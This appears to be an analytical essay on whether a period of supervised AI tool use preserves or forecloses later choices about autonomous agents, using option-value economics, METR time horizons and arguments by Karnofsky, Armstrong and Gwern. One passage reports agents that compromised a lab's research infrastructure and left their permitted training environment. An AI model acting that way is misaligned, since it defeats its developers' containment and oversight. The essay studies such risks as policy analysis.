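# Path dependence in the move from supervised AI tools to autonomous agents

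## What separates a supervised tool from an autonomous agent?

Most people first used modern AI systems as tools. A chatbot drafted an email, or a coding assistant suggested a line, and a person decided whether to use it. Developers increasingly deploy the same kind of system as an agent, which carries out a task through software with fewer checks along the way. Path dependence, an idea from economics and economic history, means that a later outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. For AI, the question is whether a period of supervised use leaves people free to decide later how much independence these systems should have, or whether the habits, designs and institutions of that period largely determine it.

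Suppose a fault in an online shop's code charges some customers twice. A developer can describe the fault to a language model, get back a few corrected lines, test them, and then add them to the code or discard them. Alternatively, the model can have access to the code and to a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. It searches the files, proposes an edit and waits for approval, then proposes to run the tests and waits again. Or the system can monitor the shop's error logs continuously, detect the double charges before any customer complains, and write and release the correction overnight, leaving a log entry that the developer finds the next morning.

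A supervised tool is an AI system whose outputs or actions a person reviews before they take effect. An agent is an AI system that uses software or other tools to take actions towards a goal. The system that waits for approval at every step fits both definitions. (Programmers also use "tool" for the software an agent uses, such as a browser or the terminal.) The overnight repair differs in its autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without a person's involvement.

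The same model could do the job in all three ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues on these grounds that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from the model's capability. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while a system that has a browser and a terminal but asks before acting has more agency and less autonomy. A developer can therefore limit an agent by restricting what it can access, how long it runs without asking, or both.

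### Five levels of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces scales of automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who define each level by the role that remains for the user. They illustrate every level with the same model, software and request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

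| Level | User's role | How the request goes | Example systems, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work; the user can take over any part | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which literature to pursue; the user can comment or pause it, but may have no way to take over | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
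| 4 | Approver | The agent displays its plan without inviting comment, and stops only for things like a login or a sign-off | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs or press an emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The role names can mislead. An "approver" oversees a level 4 agent, which stops only for consequential actions and obstacles it cannot clear, so a developer who approves every edit to the shop's code is closer to an operator or a collaborator. The step from level 3 to level 4 can also look trivial from outside. Before writing up its findings, a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

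An agent's autonomy level also does not measure how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent that fails at the same task without help. If the level 4 agent would succeed after one click of approval, the two carry similar risks.

The number of systems that have reached the top level of autonomy depends on the scale used. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, repeats the view that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, while Feng and colleagues place two research systems at level 5. On one scale in the survey, a system is fully autonomous only if it can perform all tasks without oversight or control. Level 5 in the table describes an arrangement between a user and an agent, which can exist for one narrow job.

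A more important disagreement concerns what drives autonomy upwards. *Defining AI Agents* also covers a scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence proposed by Morris and colleagues, who suggested that higher levels of autonomy arrive as capabilities advance. If autonomy simply followed capability, the history of deployment would have little effect on it. The example of the research request shows that a developer can vary the autonomy while keeping the same model, but not what developers will choose under pressure from customers and competitors.

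The two views fit together fairly well if capability sets a ceiling on useful autonomy and people choose some point below it. Feng and colleagues propose a test, called an assisted evaluation, that would locate that ceiling. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate falls short of a chosen threshold, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then further help until it passes. The agent's autonomy level depends on how much help it needed. Feng and colleagues present this as a way to measure autonomy, but it seems closer to a measure of the least supervision an agent needs, since a developer can always require more.

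### What agents can do in late 2026

The ceiling has been rising fast. The best-known measure of it is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR contracts skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

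p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and b describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is h. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR originally found that time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer.

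An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a human expert 16 hours. METR says the figure measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A supervisor who can't tell in advance which tasks the agent will reliably complete has to check all of them.

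The trend is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons, however, could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times carried a systematic error as large as the spread between people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

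A larger reservation concerns work that no program can mark automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The same summary says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

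Current agents are well able to repair the double-charging fault unattended, since a test can confirm that each customer now pays once, so whether to let them is mostly a choice. In work that requires judgement, the decision still depends largely on what the agent is capable of.

### Path dependence, lock-in and option value

The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates path dependence with railway track. The most common gauge in the world, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson had worked with it there and kept using it for the first modern railways. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge, but new lines had to connect to old ones, so Stephenson's spread. Nobody could work out today's gauge from today's trains and traffic alone, whereas a path-independent process ends at an outcome that the underlying conditions predict, whatever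 happens along the way.

Lock-in occurs when leaving an established option costs so much that people stay with it even when they would now choose another. For a railway, this switching cost means relaying track, replacing wheels and persuading the neighbouring lines to do the same. Lock-in often results from increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how a small early lead can then become permanent. Puffert notes that Paul David, another pioneer in the field, was interested in lock-in partly because it can happen before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth.

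Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a firm must pick one of two designs for its coding agents. One will turn out to be worth 10 to the firm and the other 4, but nobody yet knows which. Picking today gives an average of 7. Picking after a trial has shown which design is better gives 10, so the option is worth 3, minus any loss from the delay.

Now suppose that during the trial the firm trains its staff and writes its software around one of the designs, so that moving to the other would cost 8. If the other design proves better, moving yields 10 − 8 = 2 and staying yields 4. The firm stays, its average falls back to 7, and the option value is gone, even though the firm waited and learned which design was better. Waiting preserves the choice only if what the firm does in the meantime doesn't make one of the designs more expensive to adopt.

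Path dependence also requires that the earlier stage changed the later one. Coding assistants reached the market before coding agents, perhaps only because early models couldn't manage more than a few lines at a time. That order alone doesn't establish path dependence, since the agents of 2026 might look the same if nobody had ever sold an assistant. An example of path dependence would be agents asking for permission in the places where assistants did, when their makers would otherwise have built them differently.

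### Three claims about the tool stage

One claim is that a tool stage preserves options because people learn from supervised use what the systems do well and badly, and can still act on what they learn. Evidence for this would be cases where such experience led people to change a decision despite the drawbacks of changing course, such as a firm that replaced one agent design with another after a trial, or a regulator that withdrew autonomy it had already allowed. A long period of caution would not be enough evidence, since the firm in the earlier example was cautious and still ended up where it would have been had it chosen on the first day.

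A different claim is that the tool stage shapes the agents that follow. One sign would be a feature that has outlived its reason, as the width of the coal carts did. Stronger evidence would come from two industries or countries with equally capable models but different histories of supervised use. If their agents differ in ways that current prices, laws and tasks don't explain, history is the likely cause. This influence need not be harmful, and it can leave other choices open. For example, the tool stage might fix how agents connect to other software while leaving the law on liability entirely open.

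The remaining claim is that the tool stage makes little difference, because capability and demand determine what agents look like whichever stage came first. If so, a field that spent years with supervised tools and a field that skipped them should end up with much the same agents once they have the same models and face the same costs. Evidence for or against this is hard to find, because models have improved so quickly that almost any change in how people use them coincides with a change in what they can do. And if most developers went through the same tool stage at about the same time, their agents would be similar whether or not that stage shaped them.

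## Why might starting with tools keep options open?

The argument for starting with tools is that a company using only supervised tools can still bring in agents next year, while one that has handed its work to agents may no longer be able to manage without them. If the same is true of whole economies, starting with tools gives up fairly little. Tools deliver much of the benefit in the meantime, and people see how the systems fail while somebody is still checking the output. The tool-first path, meaning the wide deployment of supervised tools before autonomous agents are allowed, would then leave the decision about agents to people who know more than anyone does today.

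### The Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers turned this idea into a scenario called Tool AI, one of two possible futures for AI in the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025). The scenario allows powerful, often narrow systems that people can control and that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. It excludes the pursuit of very general or agentic intelligence. It explores whether such tools could supply many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Anthony Aguirre, whom Petrini and Erkers consulted, goes further in *Keep The Future Human* and argues that tools could provide almost everything humanity wants from AGI.

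"Tool AI" is not quite the same as a supervised tool. Aguirre counts an auction bidding bot among the least problematic systems because it is neither general nor especially capable, yet its bids take effect without anyone reviewing them. A requirement for review would therefore rule out a bot that a limit on generality would allow. Both approaches still postpone capable, general systems that act on their own.

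Petrini and Erkers wrote the scenario using interviews and several rounds of written feedback. The Foresight Institute names 13 contributors to the Tool AI part, including the economist Anton Korinek, Joel Leibo of DeepMind and Saffron Huang of Anthropic, but says they don't necessarily endorse it. Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term.

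That finding surprised one reader of the launch post, whose own surveys had found little support for banning AI agents. In the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a ban got one vote out of 39, though the reader acknowledged that the question had implied a permanent ban. Erkers replied that people had seen Tool AI as "a great solution, but mostly interim", and might have reacted very differently to a future "locked in forever". Erkers thought they were preserving option value, since developers could still build AGI later, ideally once society had absorbed the tools and set up systems to handle what came next.

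The interviews are weak evidence of how common this preference is among experts, because Foresight chose whom to interview and "nearly every" is not a count. They are more useful for showing what the experts wanted, which was a tool stage that people could end when they chose. Their support doesn't obviously extend to a tool stage that never ends, or to one that leads to agents regardless of what people have learned. The scenario also came late for a plan that starts with tools, since developers were already selling agents such as Devin and Manus in 2025. The tool-first argument now applies mainly to work that people haven't yet handed over to agents.

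### Choosing when a step is irreversible

Erkers's phrase has a precise meaning in economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Claude Henry did the same in a separate paper that year. The land's owner can preserve it now and build later, but can't restore the wilderness after building. Analysts usually replaced each unknown future benefit with its average, which ignores that the owner may know more by the time of the later decision.

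Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the problem out in two periods. At the start of the second, the owner learns what development and preservation are each worth. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, with a 1 in brackets if the land is developed and a 0 if it is not, and E for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Then

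value of developing now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]

value of waiting = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]

The second line has a "max" because the owner who waits gets to pick the better use after learning which it is. An owner who waited but learned nothing would have to pick one use for all cases, and could do no better than the use with the higher average. The option value is the difference between the two:

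option value = E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

It is never negative, since someone who knows the answer can always make the choice they would have made without knowing it. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. In the earlier example of the firm with two designs for its coding agents, the two terms were 10 and 7.

Fisher concludes that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting, and that the information has value only because the decision-maker is still free to act on it. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis likewise lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as conditions that must all hold for waiting to have value.

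### A two-period example with agents

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow agents in some line of work. Compared with staying on supervised tools, agents would add 10 in each period if they are safe and lose 20 in each period if they are not. The chance that they are safe is 0.7. (All of these numbers are invented.)

If the government allows agents now and can't reverse the decision, the average gain per period is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, or 2 over both periods. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first period. If it then learns whether agents are safe and allows them only if they are, the average gain in the second period is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is also the total over both periods.

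An ordinary cost-benefit test would favor adopting agents immediately, because their average value is 2 and that of tools is 0. That comparison is correct, but it leaves out the option of adopting agents only in the 70% of cases where they work.

Economists would put two different figures on this advantage. Waiting is worth 7 if the government learns and 1 if it doesn't and has to go by the average, so the option value in the formula above is 6. Acting now is worth 2, so waiting is better by 5, and this is the figure that matters for the decision. Fisher treated the environmental definition of option value and the one used in investment theory as formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. The environmental definition, which gives 6 here, measures the value of learning for somebody who has waited. The investment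 definition, which gives 5, measures the net value of waiting. The difference of 1 is what agents would have earned on average in the first period.

### What tools would have to teach

If the government learns nothing about agents during the tool stage, it enters the second period with the same odds as before. It then allows agents because their average payoff is positive, and waiting is worth 1, less than the 2 from acting immediately.

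With these numbers, even a fairly uninformative tool stage is worth having. Suppose it reveals the truth with probability r and otherwise reveals nothing. Waiting is then worth 7r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 6r, which is more than 2 when r is above one sixth.

Whether supervised use meets that standard depends on the question. In the online shop, a developer who reviewed suggested corrections for a year would learn how often the model misreads the code. The developer would learn much less about what the system does when its first correction fails and nobody is there to stop the second, because the review that makes the tool safe also prevents people from seeing what would have happened without it.

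According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, the economist Joshua Gans argues that some harms from AI in general, such as whether it will replace workers, are hard to assess without real deployment in the market, and that slowing down makes little sense in those cases. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) divides the earlier research by how it assumes society learns. Gans assumes that society learns by using the technology, while Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it learns as time passes and find that adoption should be gradual and usually speed up later.

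In a tool stage, people use AI heavily while they hold back from agents. For this to keep options open, what they learn has to remain useful later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms should time their adoption of AI, shows why it may not. A firm can learn a lot from running AI in production and still gain little for the future if all of that knowledge depends on one brittle design. A trial can produce more lasting knowledge if the firm builds it around tests and descriptions of its own work that it can reuse with a different model.

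Safety knowledge can also become outdated. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) represents this with a parameter d. When AI capability rises by ΔF, a fraction e^(−dΔF) of existing safety knowledge survives. If d is ln 2, about 0.69, half survives each unit of progress. If we loosely apply the same rate to r, a tool stage that started out fully informative would fall to r = 1/8 after three units, below the one sixth it needs. The model also allows stronger AI to make safety research more productive, which favours learning later, although people then face the earlier hazards without that knowledge. Learning first is best if research is equally productive throughout and all the knowledge transfers. AI models have been changing fast enough that full transfer seems like a strong assumption.

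Defenders of the tool-first path have a good reply, which Erkers's comment already contains. A tool stage can reveal whether agents are safe, and it also gives people time to make them safer, for example by writing liability rules or building better monitoring. Suppose this preparation raises the chance that agents are safe from 0.7 to 0.8, and that the government learns nothing else. Agents are then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 in the second period, so waiting is worth 4, compared with 2 for immediate deployment. This gain requires the government to use the time for preparations that suit the agents that eventually arrive.

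### If people can withdraw agents

In the example so far, allowing agents has been permanent. Suppose instead that the government can undo the decision, and that one period of use reveals whether agents are safe. Deploying now earns 1 on average in the first period. The government then keeps the agents if they are safe and withdraws them if they aren't. This second stage is worth 7, for a total of 8, while waiting is still worth only 7. The government learns just as much either way, but deploying now adds the first period's gain.

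The most serious problem for the tool-first argument is that reliable rollback, the withdrawal of autonomy already granted, would leave little reason to start with tools. Gans's case for moving quickly depends on reliable rollback, so it weakens if AI is hard to "un-deploy".

Rollback will rarely be certain, so let w be the chance that the government manages to withdraw agents that prove unsafe. Deploying now is then worth 2 + 6w, which is 2 if withdrawal is impossible and 8 if it is certain. This is better than waiting only when w is above five sixths, so a government that expects to succeed four times out of five should still wait.

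The result also depends on how bad the first period could be. If the loss from unsafe agents rises from 20 to 24, agents lose 0.2 on average in each period. The value of deploying with guaranteed rollback then falls to 6.8, and waiting is better again. A decision can be legally reversible even when its consequences can't be undone. An online shop can refund customers it charged twice, but if an agent publishes private medical records, its owner can't recall them, however quickly the agent is switched off.

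The government could also deploy agents in only some workplaces. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warned that some conclusions about option value change when development is a matter of degree. Suppose that deployment is irreversible and the government learns nothing about agents from tools, but it can allow agents in a tenth of workplaces and learn the truth there. That tenth is worth 0.2 over the two periods. The other nine tenths wait and are worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The total is 6.5, compared with 2 from deploying everywhere and 1 from waiting everywhere and using only tools.

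*Technology Speed Limits* makes a similar recommendation using a more general argument. Learning about a technology by deploying it risks irreversibly expanding something dangerous, but waiting to learn more delays the benefits. If a regulator doesn't know how a firm learns, an adaptive cap on how fast the firm can scale up gives the best worst-case guarantee. For the tool-first path, this suggests keeping tools as the general rule while running small trials of agents. The trials have to be representative and their failures have to be contained. Containment is harder for an agent with internet access than for a building on a plot of land.

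### Keeping the power to refuse

Fisher's landowner loses only time by waiting, because the wilderness is just as easy to preserve in the second period as in the first. A tool stage is different because people adopt AI throughout it. They reorganise their work and connect their systems to the model, so by the end, refusing agents may no longer be realistic.

Let q be the probability that this happens, so that agents arrive in the second period whether or not they are safe. In that case waiting is worth only 1. Otherwise it is worth 7. The average is

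7(1 − q) + q = 7 − 6q

which is more than 2 as long as q is below five sixths. When the power to refuse does disappear, society ends up worse off than if it had deployed agents at the start, because it gets the same agents a period later. The knowledge it gained has no effect on the outcome, as with the firm that had already trained its staff on the worse design.

Some theoretical work supports taking q seriously. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, finds that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they would need to work without it, so a temporary rise in its benefits can leave them dependent on it. Competition can also make it harder to hold out against adopting AI.

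Five sixths looks like a comfortable margin, but it assumes that the tool stage always reveals the truth and that nobody can ever withdraw an agent. With all three probabilities in the example at once, and treating them as independent, waiting is worth 1 + 6r(1 − q) and deploying now is worth 2 + 6w. Waiting is better when

r(1 − q) > w + 1/6

The left side is the chance that people both learn the truth about agents from using tools and can still refuse to deploy agents. It has to exceed the chance of withdrawing unsafe agents after deployment by enough to make up for the gain lost in the first period. Even if people are certain to learn the truth from tools, starting with tools is better only if agents would be harder to withdraw after deployment than to refuse after years of using tools.

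The inequality can fail even when conditions seem to favour caution. Suppose there is an even chance that tools reveal the truth, an even chance that refusal remains possible, and only a one in ten chance of withdrawing unsafe agents. Waiting is then worth 2.5 and deploying now is worth 2.6. But if unsafe agents lose 40 per period instead of 20, waiting is worth −0.75 and deploying now is worth −8.8. The case for starting with tools is therefore much stronger for an agent that could disable a power grid than for one that repairs a shop's billing code.

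## Will demand for agents cut the tool stage short?

Commercial pressure is the most obvious threat to people's power to refuse agents. Customers want finished work, and a company can charge more for that than for suggestions. People were arguing about how strong this pressure would be well before today's language models existed.

### Tools that calculate but don't execute

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to build a safe and extremely capable AI agent. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part of his critique about tools. His main example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

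Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents differ in one step. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent executes it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought that even artificial general intelligence should work as a tool by default, since nearly all existing software did or could.

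The separation has held up well. The model inside a coding agent produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into commands, which is why one model could repair the online shop's billing code under any amount of supervision. But if programmers can easily leave a step out, they can also easily put it back. One commenter on the post pointed out that the technology for a very capable tool would also work for a very capable agent, and that demand for agents was unlikely to shrink. Karnofsky had anticipated that some developers would build agents to outrace their rivals, and thought security measures should be used to stop them. The proposal therefore works only if demand for agents is weak or enforcement is strong.

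Karnofsky also expected tools to gain some independence. A tool that needed more data would suggest how to collect it, and programmers could drop particular review steps once those steps had proved reliable. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's later LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents* saw a problem with this kind of progress and asked how to stop people adding agency when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

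Armstrong argued that a good enough planning tool would itself recommend becoming an agent. Someone who asks for the best plan to reach a goal wants it to make good use of every available resource, including the AI, so for many goals the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent. The tool could recommend this without any hidden motive. If the shop's owner asks a chatbot how to spend less time on billing faults, "install an agent that monitors the logs" is sensible advice, and an owner who declines it will get the same advice next month.

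### What human review costs

The best-known case against relying on tools comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let h be the share of the original time that human review takes, and suppose everything else becomes k times faster. Then

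speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

The speed-up can't exceed 1/h, however large k becomes. Gwern's example is a share-trading program in which human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision. Removing all the other delays only doubles its speed.

The same formula gives the gain from dropping review. If a model takes ten minutes to write a correction for the shop and the developer takes ten minutes to review it, h is one half.

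| How much faster the model gets | Overall speed-up with review | Overall speed-up without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 20 | 11 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 200 | 101 times |

If a business keeps review, a hundredfold improvement in the model helps it hardly more than a tenfold one. The gain from dropping review is 1 + k, which grows with every improvement in the model. A business that was right to keep its reviewer this year may therefore give up much more by keeping one next year.

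Review can also make results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Although no rule required it, people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

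Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people, because a lost game harms nobody outside it. By contrast, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. Gwern argues that no high-frequency trading firm could stay profitable with many people in the loop, so people struggle to intervene before losses mount. Knight Capital's loss is evidence that firms do remove review under competition, and that doing so can lose them far more money than the saved time is worth.

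A firm deciding whether to keep its reviewer has to compare the cost of review with the cost of the errors it prevents. Suppose each review costs the shop $15 of the developer's time and prevents one serious error in every 200 corrections. (The figures are invented.) Preventing one error then costs $3,000. If the typical error means refunding a few customers, the shop should drop the review. If it means publishing everyone's address, the shop should keep it, even though the developer now accounts for almost all of the delay. Amdahl's law isn't enough to make this decision because it measures only how much review slows the work.

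The developer could also check only the corrections that touch payments, or a random tenth of all corrections. That recovers most of the speed, but the agent is then acting alone on the corrections nobody checks. Demand can end the tool stage in this way without any single decision to end it.

### Do agents learn better?

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent as well as faster. A system that can choose what to look at, how long to compute, and which example to learn from or experiment to run next should learn more than one that takes whatever data it receives.

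A toy problem from machine learning theory shows how large the advantage can be. Every number between 0 and 1 is labelled "no" if it is below a hidden cut-off and "yes" if it is above. A learner that receives labels for random numbers needs on the order of 1,000 labels to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. A learner that picks its own numbers needs ten, because it can choose the midpoint of the remaining range each time and halve the range with each label. For an acceptable error of ε, the number of labels needed falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

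Practical cases are less clear-cut but support the same conclusion. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then went from professional strength to superhuman play by playing against itself. Gwern also notes that skilled people avoid disasters, so records of their work contain few, and a system trained only on such records may fail badly outside routine conditions.

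These examples support a narrower conclusion than Gwern's, because a company can train a system as an agent and still deploy it under supervision. AlphaGo acted during training, in a game it could replay millions of times, but its owners could still have used the finished program as a tool that suggests moves to a human player. Gwern counts as agency even a network's choice of which part of an image to process, but a person can review the result whether or not the network makes that choice. The learning argument applies directly to deployment only where the useful lessons come from acting in the real world.

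If developers get the best tools by training agents, the tool stage becomes easier to leave, because each supervised tool on the market already has most of the skills it would need to work unsupervised.

### A proof with conditions

Gwern gives a short proof that the best result an agent can achieve is at least as good as the best a tool can achieve. An agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can always decline to act and simply communicate. Where acting helps, it can do better.

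The proof is about the best choice available to an agent, and an actual agent may not make that choice. Gwern acknowledges part of this by adding the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must operate long enough to gain more from exploring than it loses.

Even when those conditions are met, giving an agent access that a tool doesn't have can harm the owner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, stopped for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The agents were able to stay within their permitted environment, as the proof requires, but they left it. An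 owner who would be liable for damage, or who can't be sure that an agent will refrain from harmful actions, may reasonably prefer a system that can't take them.

The proof also leaves out the cost of checking an agent's work. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed manual review. Models have since improved a great deal, but this gap explains why a business might keep paying for review after an agent looks reliable on tests.

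Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will remain. That weaker claim seems right, though it leaves open how long people can resist the pressure.

### Prediction, bounded services and slow organisations

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that agents will outcompete tools in intelligence. He accepts that people will build agents and that humans needn't always be in the loop, but he claims that the two kinds of system specialise. Training a model to predict static data is hard to beat for turning computing power into intelligence, so a large predictor provides most of the intelligence. By his account, developers of a system like GPT-3.5 used 99.9% of the computation on the predictor and very little on the "adapter" that made it a useful chatbot.

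Barak's ratio describes an older generation of models, and developers have since moved much more of their computing to reinforcement learning. Even if the ratio still held, it wouldn't imply a long tool stage. If nearly all the computing goes into the predictor, anyone who has one can add the agent part with little additional computing.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a different market outcome, in which general intelligence consists of many AI services, each with a bounded task, and no single agent pursues its own goals across all of them. For the shop, one service might find the fault, another write the correction and another test it, with none of them responsible for "keeping the shop running". Gwern's essay lists Drexler's report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

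Drexler's argument is mostly about how much any one system does. The testing service could run all night without a person reading its results, which would make it an agent with a small job under the definitions used here. So demand could remove human review even in the world Drexler describes. The resulting agents might still be much safer than general ones, since a fault in the testing service can do only limited damage.

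Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) challenge the idea of a short tool stage more directly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that adoption in safety-critical fields has trailed innovation by decades.

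Delay of this kind would lengthen the tool stage in hospitals and courts even if nobody planned one. Whether it would preserve a choice is less clear. A hospital that hasn't yet adopted agents may have learned nothing about them, and its delay ends once the paperwork is done. Kapoor and colleagues also don't treat bottlenecks as permanent. They ask which ones society could safely remove, for example by speeding up drug testing.

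Software has fewer such constraints. In a study of how much AI speeds up developers, METR (2026) found that participants were holding back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, apparently because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. Lower pay than in the original study, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have contributed. This is evidence of strong demand for AI, but not of demand for AI that nobody checks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the leaders of AI companies promoting agents throughout 2025 and attributes their interest to users and investors.

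### The planning overhang

If brakes do hold agents back while tools keep improving, the eventual move to agents could be more abrupt. Suppose people use AI to forecast and plan for ten years but don't let it act, and the tools become far better planners than any person. The first competent agent could then use those planners from its first day. This is a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates before anyone has the software to use it. If agents had developed alongside the tools, people would have met weak ones first, with modest plans and effects.

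The argument also implies that raising a planning tool from somewhat below human level to human level would be of limited use to people, who can already plan that well, but could greatly help an agent that can't. Some who accept the argument conclude that developers should build agents sooner and improve planning tools more slowly. They also doubt the value of safety research that makes tools more reliable unless it applies to agents too, because future agents will use the same tools.

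An overhang would weaken the case for waiting. In the earlier example of a government choosing between waiting and irreversible deployment, waiting was better if there was less than a five-sixths chance that agents would arrive anyway. If the overhang doubles the loss from unsafe agents in the second period, from 20 to 40, that threshold falls to five twelfths.

The overhang will be large only if several assumptions hold. Planning must be the main thing agents lack. Otherwise, an agent with a superb planner could still fail to log in to a website or recover from an error. The agent must have access to the best planners, and people must not have already used the same planners to strengthen their defences. The restriction on agents must also last for years and then end suddenly.

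Software development hasn't met that last condition in the past few years. Companies build assistants and agents from the same models and release improvements to both within months, and agents' time horizons have grown fast but fairly steadily. Little unused planning ability can build up that way. An overhang seems more plausible in a field where the law lets AI advise but not act, if a legislature lifts the ban all at once. Small trials of agents during the tool stage would reduce the overhang by showing people what each new planner does when it can act.

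### Agents in AI companies' own research

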